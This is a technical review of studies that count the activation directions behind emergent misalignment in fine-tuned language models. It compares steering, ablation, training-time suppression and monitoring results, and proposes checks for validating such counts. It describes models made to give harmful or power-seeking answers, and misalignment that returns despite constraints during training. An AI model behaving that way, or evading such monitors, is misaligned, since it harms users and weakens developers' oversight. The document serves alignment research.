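Soligo and colleagues (2025) used one direction both to make Qwen2.5-14B misaligned and to remove nearly all of the misalignment from a fine-tuned copy. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) removed one direction from a larger Qwen model, and about half of the misalignment remained. Nadaf removed four directions at each of three layers. In a draft posted on LessWrong, Hunter sorted six misalignment vectors into three nearly unrelated groups. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati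 and Raval (2026) reported about ten dimensions in a model that reads both images and text. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* counts attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer.

| Study | Model | Training data | Layer | Method | Test | Scorer | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soligo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | Bad medical advice | Each of 48 | Difference of means between misaligned and aligned answers | Steering, ablation, transfer to another fine-tune | GPT-4o | 1 per layer |
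| Drake and Eberstadt | Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice | One band, then all | Difference of means between misaligned and aligned answers | Ablation | Qwen3-Next-80B | 1, with misalignment left over |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Qwen2.5-32B | Code, medical, financial, sports | Late layers | One difference of means per dataset | Angles between directions | None for the angles | 4 mostly distinct |
| Nadaf | Qwen2.5-14B | None for extraction, mainly financial advice for the test | 18, 24 and 30 | Decomposition of differences between prompts | Removal during and after training, injection | Qwen2.5-72B | 4 per layer |
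| Hunter | Llama-3.1-8B | Medical (twice), financial, sports, profane, malicious | Varies by model | One steering vector per model | Angles, steering across models | Judge adapted from Betley and colleagues | 3 groups |
| Gulati and Raval | Gemma 3 4B | Racist answers about photographs of faces | Several | Decomposition of raw activations | Share of variance | None for the variance | About 10 |
| *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* | Qwen2.5-3B | Medical, financial, sports | Heads in layers 17–22 | Ranking heads by their effect on a direction | Replacing heads | DeepSeek model | 5 heads per model |

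The researchers or their methods fixed most of these counts in advance. A difference of means returns one direction per layer, Nadaf chose four, and the attention-head study kept the top five. Only Hunter's three groups and Gulati and Raval's ten components depended on the data, and in both cases someone still had to choose a cutoff.

### One direction at each of 48 layers

Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices called adapters. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 18.8% of the time on the standard questions. At each of the model's 48 layers, they computed the difference between the mean activations for misaligned and aligned answers, using all the answer tokens, which gave 48 directions.

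Adding one of these directions at its own layer made the original chat model misaligned. This worked from layer 12 to layer 31, and the misalignment rate reached 50% in the central layers.

The main removal test used a model with only nine very small adapters, also trained on medical advice. Removing each layer's own direction cut misalignment from 11.25% to 0%. Removing one direction in place of all 48 cut it to 1%. The 48 directions are therefore largely redundant, like the layer-by-layer directions for refusal, and a count of 48 would mostly reflect the number of layers.

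The direction taken from the nine-adapter medical model also reduced misalignment from 20.2% to 4.5% in a model trained on reckless sports advice with 336 larger adapters. This 78% reduction, despite different training data, is good evidence that the two models have something in common. The remaining 4.5% could come from a direction specific to sports advice or from a slightly wrong estimate of a shared direction.

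Soligo and colleagues caution that emergent misalignment is more complex than a single direction. A direction can be effective even when the representation has several dimensions, because an average can overlap with all of them. In the earlier example with 11 refusal directions, ablating the average removed 92% of the shared signal even though the directions were 60° apart.

They also computed separate directions from misaligned answers about gender, medicine and finance. Steering with the gender direction made every misaligned answer sexist. These directions had cosines of 0.65 to 0.95 with the general one, so between 10% and 58% of each one's squared length is orthogonal to it. Some of that orthogonal part presumably just represents the topic. Whether to count it depends on whether sexist answers and reckless financial tips are one behavior or two.

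### A model fine-tuned along a single direction

The smallest adapters have rank one. Such an adapter multiplies the incoming activation x by a fixed vector A to get a single number, then outputs that multiple of another fixed vector B:

output = (A·x)B

Soligo and colleagues placed these adapters where their output goes straight into the residual stream, and found that one adapter was enough to cause emergent misalignment. By construction, fine-tuning with one adapter adds exactly one direction at one layer.

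The cosine between B and the difference of means at the same layer was only 0.04, while random directions in this space typically have cosines of about 0.01. The two directions are almost perpendicular, yet either one can make the model misaligned.

One possible explanation is that both vectors contain a small relevant part and a lot of irrelevant material. At layer 24, removing the difference-of-means component from B reduced misalignment by 30%, even though a cosine of 0.04 means this component is only 0.04² = 0.16% of B's squared length. Removing the same direction from the whole residual stream at layer 24 reduced misalignment by 76%, so B must also cause some of the misalignment by another route.

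The other explanation is that later layers turn different inputs into similar changes. When the researchers steered with each vector separately, the resulting changes in later activations had cosine similarities of up to 0.42, well above those for random vectors.

The effective-dimension formula that Domingues and colleagues used for behavior scores can also be applied to directions. For two directions with cosine c, it gives

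effective dimension = 2 / (1 + c²).

The result is 2.0 for the two original vectors at layer 24 and 1.7 for their effects in later layers of the same model, so the two directions become somewhat closer to a single direction.

Counting adapters gives yet another number, though the experimenters chose the total of nine. In the nine-adapter model, Soligo and colleagues concluded that two adapters carried specifically medical misalignment and six carried general misalignment. Steering with the two subsets supported this division, but classifiers using the adapters' outputs were right at most 69% of the time, so it isn't clear-cut.

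### Why half the misalignment survived in a larger model

Drake and Eberstadt ran a similar removal test on Qwen2.5-32B after fine-tuning all of its weights on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own misalignment direction in the most effective band of layers cut its misalignment rate from 21.4% to 9.8%. Removing a random direction left the rate near 22%. Each rate comes from 800 answers, so the drop is much too large to be sampling noise.

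The choice of layers explains much of the difference between this result and the near-complete removal at 14B. Drake and Eberstadt also removed the direction at every layer, which cut the rate to 3.1%. The table compares the share of misalignment removed in this model and in the one-adapter model from Soligo and colleagues.

| Model | Removal at one layer or band | Removal at all layers |
|---|---|---|
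| 14B, one rank-one adapter | 76% | 98% |
| 32B, all weights fine-tuned | 54% | 86% |

Removing the direction everywhere brings the two results within 12 percentage points of each other. The true gap may be wider, because this edit made the 32B model less coherent, and Drake and Eberstadt count incoherent answers as not misaligned.

The rest of the gap is hard to attribute, since the two experiments also differ in model size, fine-tuning method, prompt format and judge. The judge is the least likely cause. On 678 answers, Drake and Eberstadt's judge agreed with GPT-4o 97.8% of the time on whether an answer was misaligned, and the two judges' alignment scores correlated at 0.976.

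The fine-tuning method is a more plausible explanation. When a model learns misalignment through one added direction, it is unusually easy to remove the misalignment by removing one direction. When all the weights can change, training can spread the behavior more widely. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by keeping only the largest R components of the 32B model's weight change. Misalignment rose steadily with R until it was close to that of the full model, so no single component was enough to reproduce the full model's misalignment.

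In Soligo and colleagues' own results, removing a direction also left more of the misalignment in models with more adapters, with 2% remaining in the one-adapter model, about 9% in the nine-adapter model and 22% in the 336-adapter model. But the direction removed from the 336-adapter model came from a different fine-tune, so this isn't a controlled test of adapter size either. A fair test would require training the same model on the same data with adapters of different sizes, extracting a direction from each, and removing it at the same layers.

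### Four directions chosen before training

Nadaf extracted directions from Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model wrote an answer under a neutral prompt, then read that answer twice, once after a prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the writer as careful. Because the answer was the same both times, only the prompts could make the activations differ.

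For each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code), Nadaf computed 288 difference vectors, one for each of 12 prompt pairs at each of 24 layers. Nadaf then decomposed these vectors and kept the top four directions, choosing the number in advance to compare directions for persona, writing style and topic at equal rank.

An estimate from the same data would have been lower, since the stable rank of the persona differences was between 2.0 and 2.3 in every domain. Readers could also mistake other numbers in the paper for the number of directions. Nadaf summarized the four domains with a shared subspace of eight directions, removed up to four directions at each of three layers (12 in all), and injected only one per layer.

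The domains' subspaces overlap a great deal. The average squared cosine between two of them was 0.513, which is like sharing about two of their four dimensions. For two random subspaces of this size, it would be 0.0008.

### Removal during training

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad financial advice while removing the four directions at layers 18, 24 and 30, at every token, and stopped removing them for testing. The misalignment rate was 0.0%, compared with 27.7% after ordinary fine-tuning (2,100 answers in each condition). When four random directions per layer were removed instead, the rate was 27.5%. The result also held for sports advice, where the rate fell from 25.9% to 0.0%.

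Removing four directions per layer was enough in this setting. Fewer might also have been enough, but none of Nadaf's trained models had only one, two or three removed.

As in Winninger's refusal experiments, the random control is weak because four random directions out of 5,120 carry only about 0.08% of an activation's squared length. Nadaf did not run a control that removed other directions with as large a share as the ones tested. Some of the effect could therefore come from removing any large part of the activations during training.

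The edit also prevented the model from learning what the training data taught. Bad answers to financial questions fell from 90.2% to zero, exceeding the limit of five percentage points that Nadaf had set for this loss. This measurement isn't independent of the one for emergent misalignment, since both use the judge's alignment score. Still, the edit may have removed the ability to play any bad character, which would be a broader change than removing emergent misalignment. The persona directions also overlap with a direction for the model's usual assistant character, but Nadaf ruled out that overlap as the explanation, because misalignment stayed at 0.0% when the experiment left that direction intact.

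Intervening during training can also increase misalignment. In a 7B model, Drake and Eberstadt steered away from the misalignment direction throughout training on medical advice, and misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7%. Random steering left it at or below the starting rate. Misalignment probably rose because steering subtracts a fixed amount, which the model can learn to add back. Nadaf's edit sets the component along the chosen directions to zero, whatever its size, and also blocks the training signal along them. The two results can therefore disagree without implying different numbers of directions.

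### Removal after training

When Nadaf removed the same directions from an already misaligned model as it wrote its answers, the misalignment rate fell only from 27.9% to 17.7%, a 36% cut (95% interval: 17% to 52%). Soligo and colleagues had cut misalignment by 78% in a version of the same base model, using one direction from a different fine-tune.

In this comparison, up to 12 directions removed less misalignment than one did, so a larger count doesn't mean a more thorough edit. Nadaf extracted directions from prompts describing a writer, while Soligo and colleagues used misaligned answers, which are closer to the behavior under test. Nadaf also edited only three of the 48 layers, and the two studies used different questions and judges. With so many differences, the comparison can't show whether the base model has one misalignment direction or several.

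Injection gave a much stronger result. Nadaf added only the leading direction to the original model at each of the three layers. As the dose rose from 10% to 30% of a typical activation's length, misalignment rose from 0.0% to 45.4%, while random directions had no effect. The 45.4% figure depends on the scoring. Counting answers close to the training topic, and averaging over answers instead of groups of questions, gives 58.3% for the same text.

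One direction per layer can therefore cause misalignment in this model, but removing up to four per layer leaves most of the misalignment in place after training. The same asymmetry appeared with refusal.

Editing the weights after training worked even less well, and none of the three edits Nadaf tried removed the misalignment. One subtracted the persona part of the weight change, which was only 0.3% of the change's total size. Another removed the persona directions from the matrices that write into the residual stream. After that edit, injection brought misalignment back at the same dose as before, and about 97% of the newly extracted persona subspace lay inside the space the edit was meant to clear.

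All three edits used the same method to translate activation directions into weights, so a different method might succeed. But we can't tell from a count made in activations how many directions someone would have to remove from the weights.

### Whether different bad data produce the same direction

Soligo and colleagues' successful transfer suggests that fine-tuning on medical, financial and sports advice produces the same direction, at least in part. Nadaf also found that the three datasets moved activations in similar ways, with a sharing index of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. If the direction is the same for all three, a single edit might cover them all.

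Drake and Eberstadt reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They measured cosines after whitening, which rescales activations so that they vary equally in all directions. This keeps a few high-variance directions from making the directions being compared look more similar than they are. The whitened cosine was 0.27 between the code and medical directions and between 0.03 and 0.12 for the other five pairs. These cosines give the four directions an effective dimension of about 3.8, out of a maximum of four.

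Training noise can't explain such low cosines. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the code fine-tuning with different random seeds, the resulting directions had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 with each other.

The choice of coordinates explains much more, so the disagreement is mostly about measurement. The financial and sports directions had a cosine of 0.57 before whitening and 0.04 after it, which gives the pair an effective dimension of 1.5 before and 2.0 after. For the same two kinds of advice in Llama-3.1-8B, Hunter reported a cosine of 0.746 without whitening. The cosine therefore differed much less between the two models in ordinary coordinates than it did between the two coordinate systems in one model.

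Whitening may be better for judging whether two directions share anything specific, but the whitened cosine would make their overlap under standard ablation look negligible. Standard ablation works in ordinary coordinates, where removing one of these directions also removes 0.57² = 32% of the other's squared length.

Behavioral transfer tests don't settle how many directions carry emergent misalignment, because they used different pairs of datasets. Soligo and colleagues' medical direction worked on a sports model, but Drake and Eberstadt's code direction failed to remove misalignment from a medical model. The code direction may have failed because code differs from advice, but the fine-tuning method also differed. The code direction came from a LoRA model, while the medical model had all its weights fine-tuned.

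### Three groups of misalignment vectors

Hunter compared six versions of Llama-3.1-8B, two trained on bad medical advice and one each on risky financial advice, reckless sports advice, profane but mostly helpful answers, and malicious data. The two medical vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.853, and the profane and malicious vectors had a similarity of 0.412. The average medical vector was 100.2° from the average of the profane and malicious vectors. Hunter concluded that the three groups have independent mechanisms.

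The angles support this only weakly. Hunter treats an angle below 45° as a sign of shared structure, but two random directions with 4,096 coordinates are almost always within 3° of perpendicular, so even an angle of 60° would show substantial sharing. At 100.2°, the vectors point somewhat away from each other, whereas unrelated directions would be closer to perpendicular. One possible reason is tone, because bad medical advice can sound calm and professional while profanity doesn't. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* warns that differences of means may include such differences in content or style.

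Hunter's comparison is also limited because it uses vectors from different layers in different models, and each vector comes from a single training run. Hunter trained both models in the profane and malicious group, so the grouping may partly reflect the training recipe. But the two medical vectors match closely even though they came from different groups of researchers, which suggests that the recipe isn't the whole explanation. The draft is also inconsistent, since Hunter claims elsewhere in it that a shared component explains 60–80% of the similarities.

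Hunter's steering results are harder to explain by independent mechanisms. The profane and malicious vectors were 57–64% effective on models trained on medical, financial and sports advice, although vectors from those models were only 12–15% effective on the profane and malicious models. Nearly perpendicular vectors can have similar effects, as they did in the one-adapter model.

Some of the separation is probably real, though. Hunter's profanity-trained model was verbally aggressive but mostly gave useful information, which is different from giving dangerous medical advice. Calling both "emergent misalignment" may raise the number of directions found only because the term covers two behaviors.

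The attention-head study gives some evidence of a shared mechanism without comparing angles. It took three Qwen2.5-3B models, one trained on medical advice, one on financial advice and one on sports advice, and ranked the heads in each by how much they moved activations toward that model's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for every model. Replacing each model's top five heads with the same heads from the original model cut misalignment from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model.

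These rates come from only nine prompts, but replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect. We can't infer the number of directions from the five heads, because one head can write along many directions and several heads can write along the same one.

### Ten components of ordinary variance

Gulati and Raval fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on about 1,500 racist answers to questions about photographs of faces. The model then gave harmful answers about unrelated images. When they decomposed its activations at the final token, ten components held 60–70% of the variance, so they inferred that misalignment occupies a low-dimensional subspace.

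The calculation doesn't isolate misalignment because it uses the fine-tuned model's raw activations, not the difference from the original model or between harmful and harmless answers. The variance therefore includes everything that differs between prompts, such as the subject of the picture and the wording of the question. Li and Subramani found a similar concentration of variance in a related model, Gemma 2 2B, on ordinary English sentences.

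The published formula also doesn't subtract the average activation first. Suppose the average has a squared length of 60, and the variation around it has a squared length of 40, spread evenly over 1,000 perpendicular directions. The first component would be the average, and the top ten would hold just over 60% of the total, so the activations would appear to have about ten important dimensions even though they vary along 1,000.

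Gulati and Raval found that ten components held 60–70% of the variance in each of their fine-tuned models, although the average misalignment score rose from 39 with the smallest adapters to 71 with the largest. This would be expected if the components mostly reflected the model and the prompts. Decomposing the original model's activations on the same prompts would test this directly. If ten components held as much of the variance there, the concentration would not be evidence of anything specific to misalignment.

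Even finding ten components in the right differences wouldn't show that ten directions cause the behavior, because a direction can have high variance but little effect on the model's output. Testing this would require removing progressively more components and scoring the model's answers each time.

The study's behavioral test instead used one direction, the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models. Steering against it at layer 20 lowered the misalignment score from 70.71 to 50.36. These scores are the judge's severity ratings for the worst of three answers, averaged over questions, so they can't be compared with the misalignment rates in the other studies. Much of the remaining score depended on the layer and steering strength. At layer 25, the strength used at layer 20 left the score at 69.09, while a weaker one lowered it to 55.32. The remaining 50 points at layer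 20 therefore don't mean that nine more directions are involved.

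## Which estimates can guide a safety intervention

Estimates that range from one direction to ten don't show how to stop emergent misalignment. A developer needs to know how many directions a particular intervention requires, not the true number, if there is one. The number required can differ between monitoring for a behavior, editing it out of a finished model and preventing it during training.

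### A different count for each decision

The relevant estimate for a monitor is the smallest number of directions that detects every known kind of misbehavior with an acceptable false alarm rate. One direction is enough only if every kind of misbehavior shifts the activations along that direction.

A single direction seems unlikely to be enough for monitoring emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B on several harmful datasets and extracted a difference-of-means direction from each model. The medical and financial directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the average for the medical and insecure-code directions was −0.04. A monitor that used only the medical direction would probably miss misalignment learned from code.

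The direction found depends on the format of the examples as well as their topic. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as coding tasks with the same content, the new direction in Qwen2.5-32B had a cosine of only 0.46 with the original. A developer building a monitor therefore needs examples in several formats.

Monitoring more directions can produce more false alarms. If ten directions each trigger a false alarm on 1% of harmless prompts, a monitor that combines them could trigger one on as many as 10%.

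An inference-time edit needs only enough directions to bring residual misbehavior below a limit with tolerable side effects. It doesn't have to erase all information about the behavior. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removed ten directions related to the language of a text from four models. In three of them, the accuracy of an existing classifier fell to between 24% and 36%, but a newly trained classifier could still recognize the language. Removing directions until every new classifier fails may therefore remove far more than an edit needs.

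The same result is a reason for developers who combine an edit with a monitor to retrain the monitor on edited activations. The edit can stop the existing monitor from working even though the information is still there.

A training-time constraint has to cover every direction that training could use to produce the behavior. Training will use any unconstrained direction that helps fit the data, so the count has to include directions the model doesn't use yet. The count may also grow with longer training. It is therefore the hardest of these counts to establish from a finished model.

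### Checking a count before using it

A developer could check a proposed count as follows:

1. Fix the score, the acceptable residual rate and the acceptable loss of ability before extracting any directions. Otherwise it is easy to pick a threshold afterward that gives a convenient count. The acceptable rate must also be above the judge's false-positive rate, or no edit will reach it.
2. Repeat the experiment in a grid with at least two layers, two extraction methods and two judges. This shows which choices the count depends on. If the developer picks the best layer, a permutation test should repeat that search with shuffled labels.
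3. Extract directions from separate halves of the data. If the halves disagree, the extra directions may be estimation errors.
4. Remove random subspaces that match the tested one in rank and in the amount of activation they remove. This shows how much of the effect comes from general disturbance.
5. Choose the count on one set of prompts and test it on another. Choosing the smallest count that passes favors lucky results.
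6. Measure what the model loses, including coherence, general ability and willingness to answer harmless requests. An edit that breaks the model can also lower its rate of misbehavior.
7. Report the range of counts, with the settings that produced each one.

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried to prevent misalignment by suppressing certain internal features during training. They used 44 prompts to choose the features and 29 different prompts for the final evaluation. Under strong suppression, less misalignment remained on the selection prompts than on the new ones, so testing only on the selection prompts would have overstated how well the intervention worked.

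The unedited model also needs to misbehave on the new prompts. Li and colleagues measured how far 822 prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activation space. Prompts closer to that data tended to draw more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, though this figure may be slightly overstated because they reported the best layer. A test set far from the fine-tuning data could therefore make an edit look successful when there was little misbehavior to remove.

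### Directions from two halves of the data

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) provides a good example of split-half testing, although the behavior isn't misalignment. Llama-3.3-70B received 100 requests that conflicted mildly with its values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. It asked for clarification on 42 of them.

Jalal-Kamali computed a difference of means from half of the requests, at layer 40 and the last token before the reply, then ablated this direction at all 80 layers while the model answered the other half. Jalal-Kamali then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure. The table adds 95% Wilson intervals, which suit small samples, for the rates that remained after ablation.

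| Test half | Clarifying questions before ablation | After ablation | 95% interval after ablation | After ablating a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 21 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 10–31% | 19 of 50 |
| Halves swapped | 23 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 4–21% | 23 of 50 |

The reductions are clear, but the remaining rates are uncertain. If the developer's limit were 20%, the first test's measured rate of 18% would pass, but there would still be a good chance that the true rate was above the limit. Combining the two tests gives 14 of 100, with an interval of 9–22%, though this pools results from two slightly different edits.

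The two directions had a cosine of 0.82. Suppose each is a shared axis plus an independent error of the same size, and c is the cosine between each estimate and the axis. The cosine between the estimates is then about c², so

c² ≈ 0.82 and c ≈ 0.91.

Ablating either estimate would leave 18% of the squared length of a signal along the shared axis. Some of the remaining clarifying questions could therefore come from an imperfect estimate of one direction rather than from a second direction. Under the same assumptions, ablating a direction computed from all 100 requests would leave only about 10%, but no unused requests would remain for testing.

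The extraction method affects this stability. Jalal-Kamali also fitted a linear direction with a ridge penalty, which separated the test requests about as well as the difference of means did, with AUCs of 0.96 and 0.91 compared with 0.89 and 0.96. But the ridge directions from the two halves had a cosine of only 0.29. A researcher who compared only the angle between them might infer two mechanisms, when much of the difference could be sampling error.

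Comparing steering vectors from a small sample and the full dataset is a weaker test of stability than comparing vectors from separate halves, because the sample shares examples with the full dataset. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) drew 25 random subsets at each sample size and compared their steering vectors with the vector from all 500 examples. Vectors stabilized faster for behaviors that were easier to steer, but the cosine must reach 1 for any behavior once the subset includes all 500 examples.

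A stable direction can still represent something other than the intended behavior. Jalal-Kamali trained a probe on the 70B model's activations to predict whether the model would ask for clarification. The probe's balanced accuracy was 0.87. A similar probe on a 1B model's activations reached 0.72, although the 1B model had not written any of the responses. Some of the signal therefore seems to come from how ambiguous the requests were. Split-half testing wouldn't reveal this, because both halves of the data would contain that signal.

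### Harder random controls

A random subspace used as a control needs to have the same rank as the chosen subspace, because removing many directions can do damage whatever they represent. *Refit the Probe* (2026) removed 256 random directions from the 768 available in a layer of Pythia-160M. Performance fell by about 2% on an odd-or-even counting task, but by 42% on a bracket-matching task. Comparing the removal of 256 chosen directions with the removal of one random direction would not show how much of the damage came from the number removed.

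Matching the rank isn't enough, because a random control can still remove much less activation energy, which is the average squared length of the part removed. Jalal-Kamali's random control was weak on this measure, as Nadaf's was, since one random direction in Llama-3.3-70B holds only about 0.01% of the total energy. Ablating it did change the wording of 42 of the 50 answers in one test and 44 of the 50 in the other. This shows that the ablation had some effect, but not that it disturbed the model as much as ablating the chosen direction did.

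To match energy, an experimenter can mix directions that carry different amounts of it. Suppose the tested direction has an energy of 8, and two uncorrelated control directions have energies of 20 and 1. A unit vector that puts a share w of its squared length on the first control direction and the rest on the second has an energy of

20w + 1(1 − w).

Setting this equal to 8 gives w = 7/19 ≈ 0.37. In a real model, the experimenter would draw many random mixtures of high-energy directions and keep those that match the tested subspace and are nearly perpendicular to it.

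*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) used a similar control for SAE latents. It tested 26 latents linked to a model correcting itself after steering had disrupted its answer. Zeroing them reduced the self-correction rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Zeroing three sets of random latents, matched for how often and how strongly they fired, gave an average rate of 4.2%. The reduction is small, but the general disturbance from switching off active latents doesn't seem to explain it.

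A matched control can still be too easy or too harsh. A few very large coordinates may hold most of a layer's energy, and removing them could damage the model in ways unrelated to the behavior. *H-Probes* (2026) therefore used a series of controls, from random directions to the main components of the activations at the tokens most relevant to the task. Experimenters should also test several random subspaces, as *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) did with five.

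That study also kept the average activation in place during ablation. If P is the projection onto the chosen directions and μ is the average activation, the edit is

x' = x − P(x − μ).

This reduces the damage from setting a component to zero, and using the same formula for the controls makes the comparison fairer.

### An invented grid

All the numbers in this example are invented. A misaligned model gives bad answers to 30% of 400 different test prompts. The developer decides in advance that the 95% interval for the rate of bad answers after the edit must lie below 8%, and that the edit may lower the score on a test of general ability by at most two points. In each setting, the developer extracts one direction per topic and removes up to four of them.

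| Invented setting | Layer | Method | Judge | Split-half cosine | Bad answers after removing 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 | Count | Ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | Difference of means | First | 0.88 | 11% / 4% / 4% / 3% | 2 | 0.8 points |
| B | 20 | Difference of means | Second | 0.85 | 13% / 4% / 3% / 3% | 2 | 1.1 points |
| C | 20 | Linear probe | Second | 0.30 | 24% / 17% / 10% / 4% | 4 | 3.1 points |

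A rate of 4% has an interval of about 2.5–6.4%, so it passes. Settings A and B both give a count of two directions, despite using different layers and judges. Setting C gives a count of four, but that edit reduces the model's ability too much. Since B and C differ only in the extraction method, the difference in their counts must come from the method.

The low split-half cosine in C suggests that its later directions may be removing what the first ones missed. The developer could check this by repeating C with more data. If the cosine rises and the count falls to two, estimation error probably caused the extra directions. If the cosine rises and the count stays at four, the probes are consistently finding directions that are less useful for removal.

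The developer should report counts of two, two and four, along with the side effects of each edit. An average of about three would describe none of the edits. For an inference-time edit, the disagreement doesn't rule out using A or B, because the developer needs only one edit that works. The chosen edit still has to pass on new prompts, since the developer used these 400 prompts to help select the count. The grid provides little evidence about how many directions a monitor or a training constraint would need.

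### Removing more dimensions from a steering vector

A steering vector intended for something else can still weaken a model's refusals. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) learned a direction to remove from the steering vector so that it kept its intended effect without weakening refusals. They also tried removing two, four and eight perpendicular directions from a vector that made Qwen2.5-7B more power-seeking. The table gives the change from the unsteered model.

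| Dimensions removed | Attack success (percentage points) | Power-seeking score (out of 10) | False refusals (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +8.9 | +1.10 | +0.2 |
| 1 | −6.8 | +1.11 | +0.4 |
| 2 | −8.7 | +0.49 | +1.0 |
| 4 | −6.8 | +0.96 | +0.6 |
| 8 | −6.0 | +0.95 | +0.4 |

Attack success is the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, averaged over seven attack scenarios. The power-seeking score shows whether the vector still has its intended effect, so a higher score is better. False refusals are refusals of harmless requests.

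Removing one dimension lowered attack success by 15.7 points compared with the original steering vector, and made the model safer than it was without steering. Removing two lowered attack success slightly more, but also eliminated over half of the intended steering effect. Removing four or eight gave no clear improvement over removing one. The test covered only one model and one steered behavior. The published table has no uncertainty intervals, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

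The test also can't show how many dimensions refusal has, because Li and Kasneci removed the dimensions from a single fixed vector. If v is this vector and Pv is the part of it in the removed subspace, then removing the whole subspace leaves v − Pv, and so does removing only the direction of Pv. For example, removing the first two coordinates from (3, 4, 12) leaves (0, 0, 12). Removing only the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) gives the same result.

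One well-chosen direction can therefore match the removal of any higher-dimensional subspace in this test, so the differences between the rows must come from what the optimization found. But a model's activations vary between prompts, so ablating one direction from all of them generally can't match ablating a whole subspace.

The number of dimensions could matter if one subspace had to repair several steering vectors. Across three behaviors, the learned directions had cosines between 0.24 and 0.84. In Qwen2.5-7B, Li and Kasneci averaged the three directions and removed the average from the steering vector for a fourth behavior, sycophancy. This cut the increase in attack success from 10.6 to 4.7 points.

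### Misalignment that returns with longer training

The weights stay fixed in the steering test, so the model can't adapt to the edit. Ustaomeroglu and Qu studied the harder case in which training continues under a constraint. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for SAE latents at layer 20 that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. They then fine-tuned the original model on bad financial advice and penalized any movement of 20 selected latents in the harmful direction.

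After one pass through the training data, misalignment was 40% without the penalty. A moderate penalty reduced it to 21%, and the strongest reduced it to 2.8%, although 12% of answers were then incoherent. The same 20 latents also worked when the training data came from other domains. Across six domains, a fairly strong penalty cut misalignment by an average of 93% while the model still learned most of the narrow task.

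Ustaomeroglu and Qu also varied the number of latents they constrained. Misalignment dropped sharply at about 13. The three latents added just before the drop had little effect on their own, so the result seems to depend on constraining enough latents together. The number 13 may not be the size of the misalignment mechanism.

Longer training undermines that reading. Misalignment gradually returned at every plotted penalty strength, reaching about 32% in one model after two epochs. That model had a weaker penalty than the one that reached 2.8%, and the longer runs used a different learning-rate schedule, so comparing the two rates doesn't directly measure how much misalignment returned. But the penalty stayed near zero throughout the longer run, so the blocked latents remained suppressed while misalignment came back.

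Several tests suggest that the model learned other ways to produce misalignment at or before layer 20. Misalignment still returned when the researchers froze all the later layers. Replacing the layer-20 activation of each generated token with the original model's activation eliminated the misalignment. This shows where the signal is, but not how many directions carry it, because the test replaces the whole activation.

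A new search in the model where misalignment had re-emerged found 20 latents that could still affect misalignment, though less strongly than the original set. Constraining a combined set of 100 latents kept misalignment lower throughout longer training. This may have blocked some of the other ways misalignment could return, but the combined set also had 80 more latents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new ones.

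A stricter constraint might hold for longer. Nadaf prevented misalignment by removing four directions at each of three layers during fine-tuning, but the model also failed to learn the narrow task. A developer who wants the model to learn the task needs to test both alignment and task performance after the full planned training run. The number of directions that worked in a shorter run gives little assurance about a longer one.

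### Whether to act on one dominant direction

One direction is often a sensible starting point for an edit because it is easier to estimate and test than a large subspace and usually changes less of the model. Jalal-Kamali's direction removed more than half of the clarifying questions in both tests, while random directions removed almost none. One well-chosen direction can have a large effect even on refusal, for which researchers have found many directions.

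Choosing a better direction can also help more than adding another. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average attack success rate was 24.5% without steering and 35.0% with the original steering vectors. Removing one direction from each vector lowered the rate only to 33.6% when it was the standard refusal direction, but to 15.7% when it was the direction Li and Kasneci learned for that vector.

Relying on one direction is hardest to justify when the remaining failures are serious or an attacker can look for them. An edit that reduces harmful answers from 20% to 4% still leaves 40,000 harmful answers in a million similar requests. The average may also hide a category that the edit barely affects, and attackers will concentrate on whatever still works.

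Ablating one model's dominant direction from another may increase misalignment, so a developer can't assume that an edit will be harmless in a new fine-tune. Li and colleagues took the dominant direction from an Olmo model trained on insecure code and ablated it from a model trained on bad medical advice. Misalignment increased, whereas ablating the medical model's own direction reduced it.

For a finished model, it makes sense to start with the best single direction and add more only if they reduce misbehavior on new prompts without harming the model's abilities too much. A monitor for emergent misalignment should probably use several directions, because missing a kind of case is a serious failure and known directions transfer poorly between some datasets. A single direction is a risky choice for a training constraint unless it stays effective throughout the run, since even 20 latents chosen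 for their causal effects did not.
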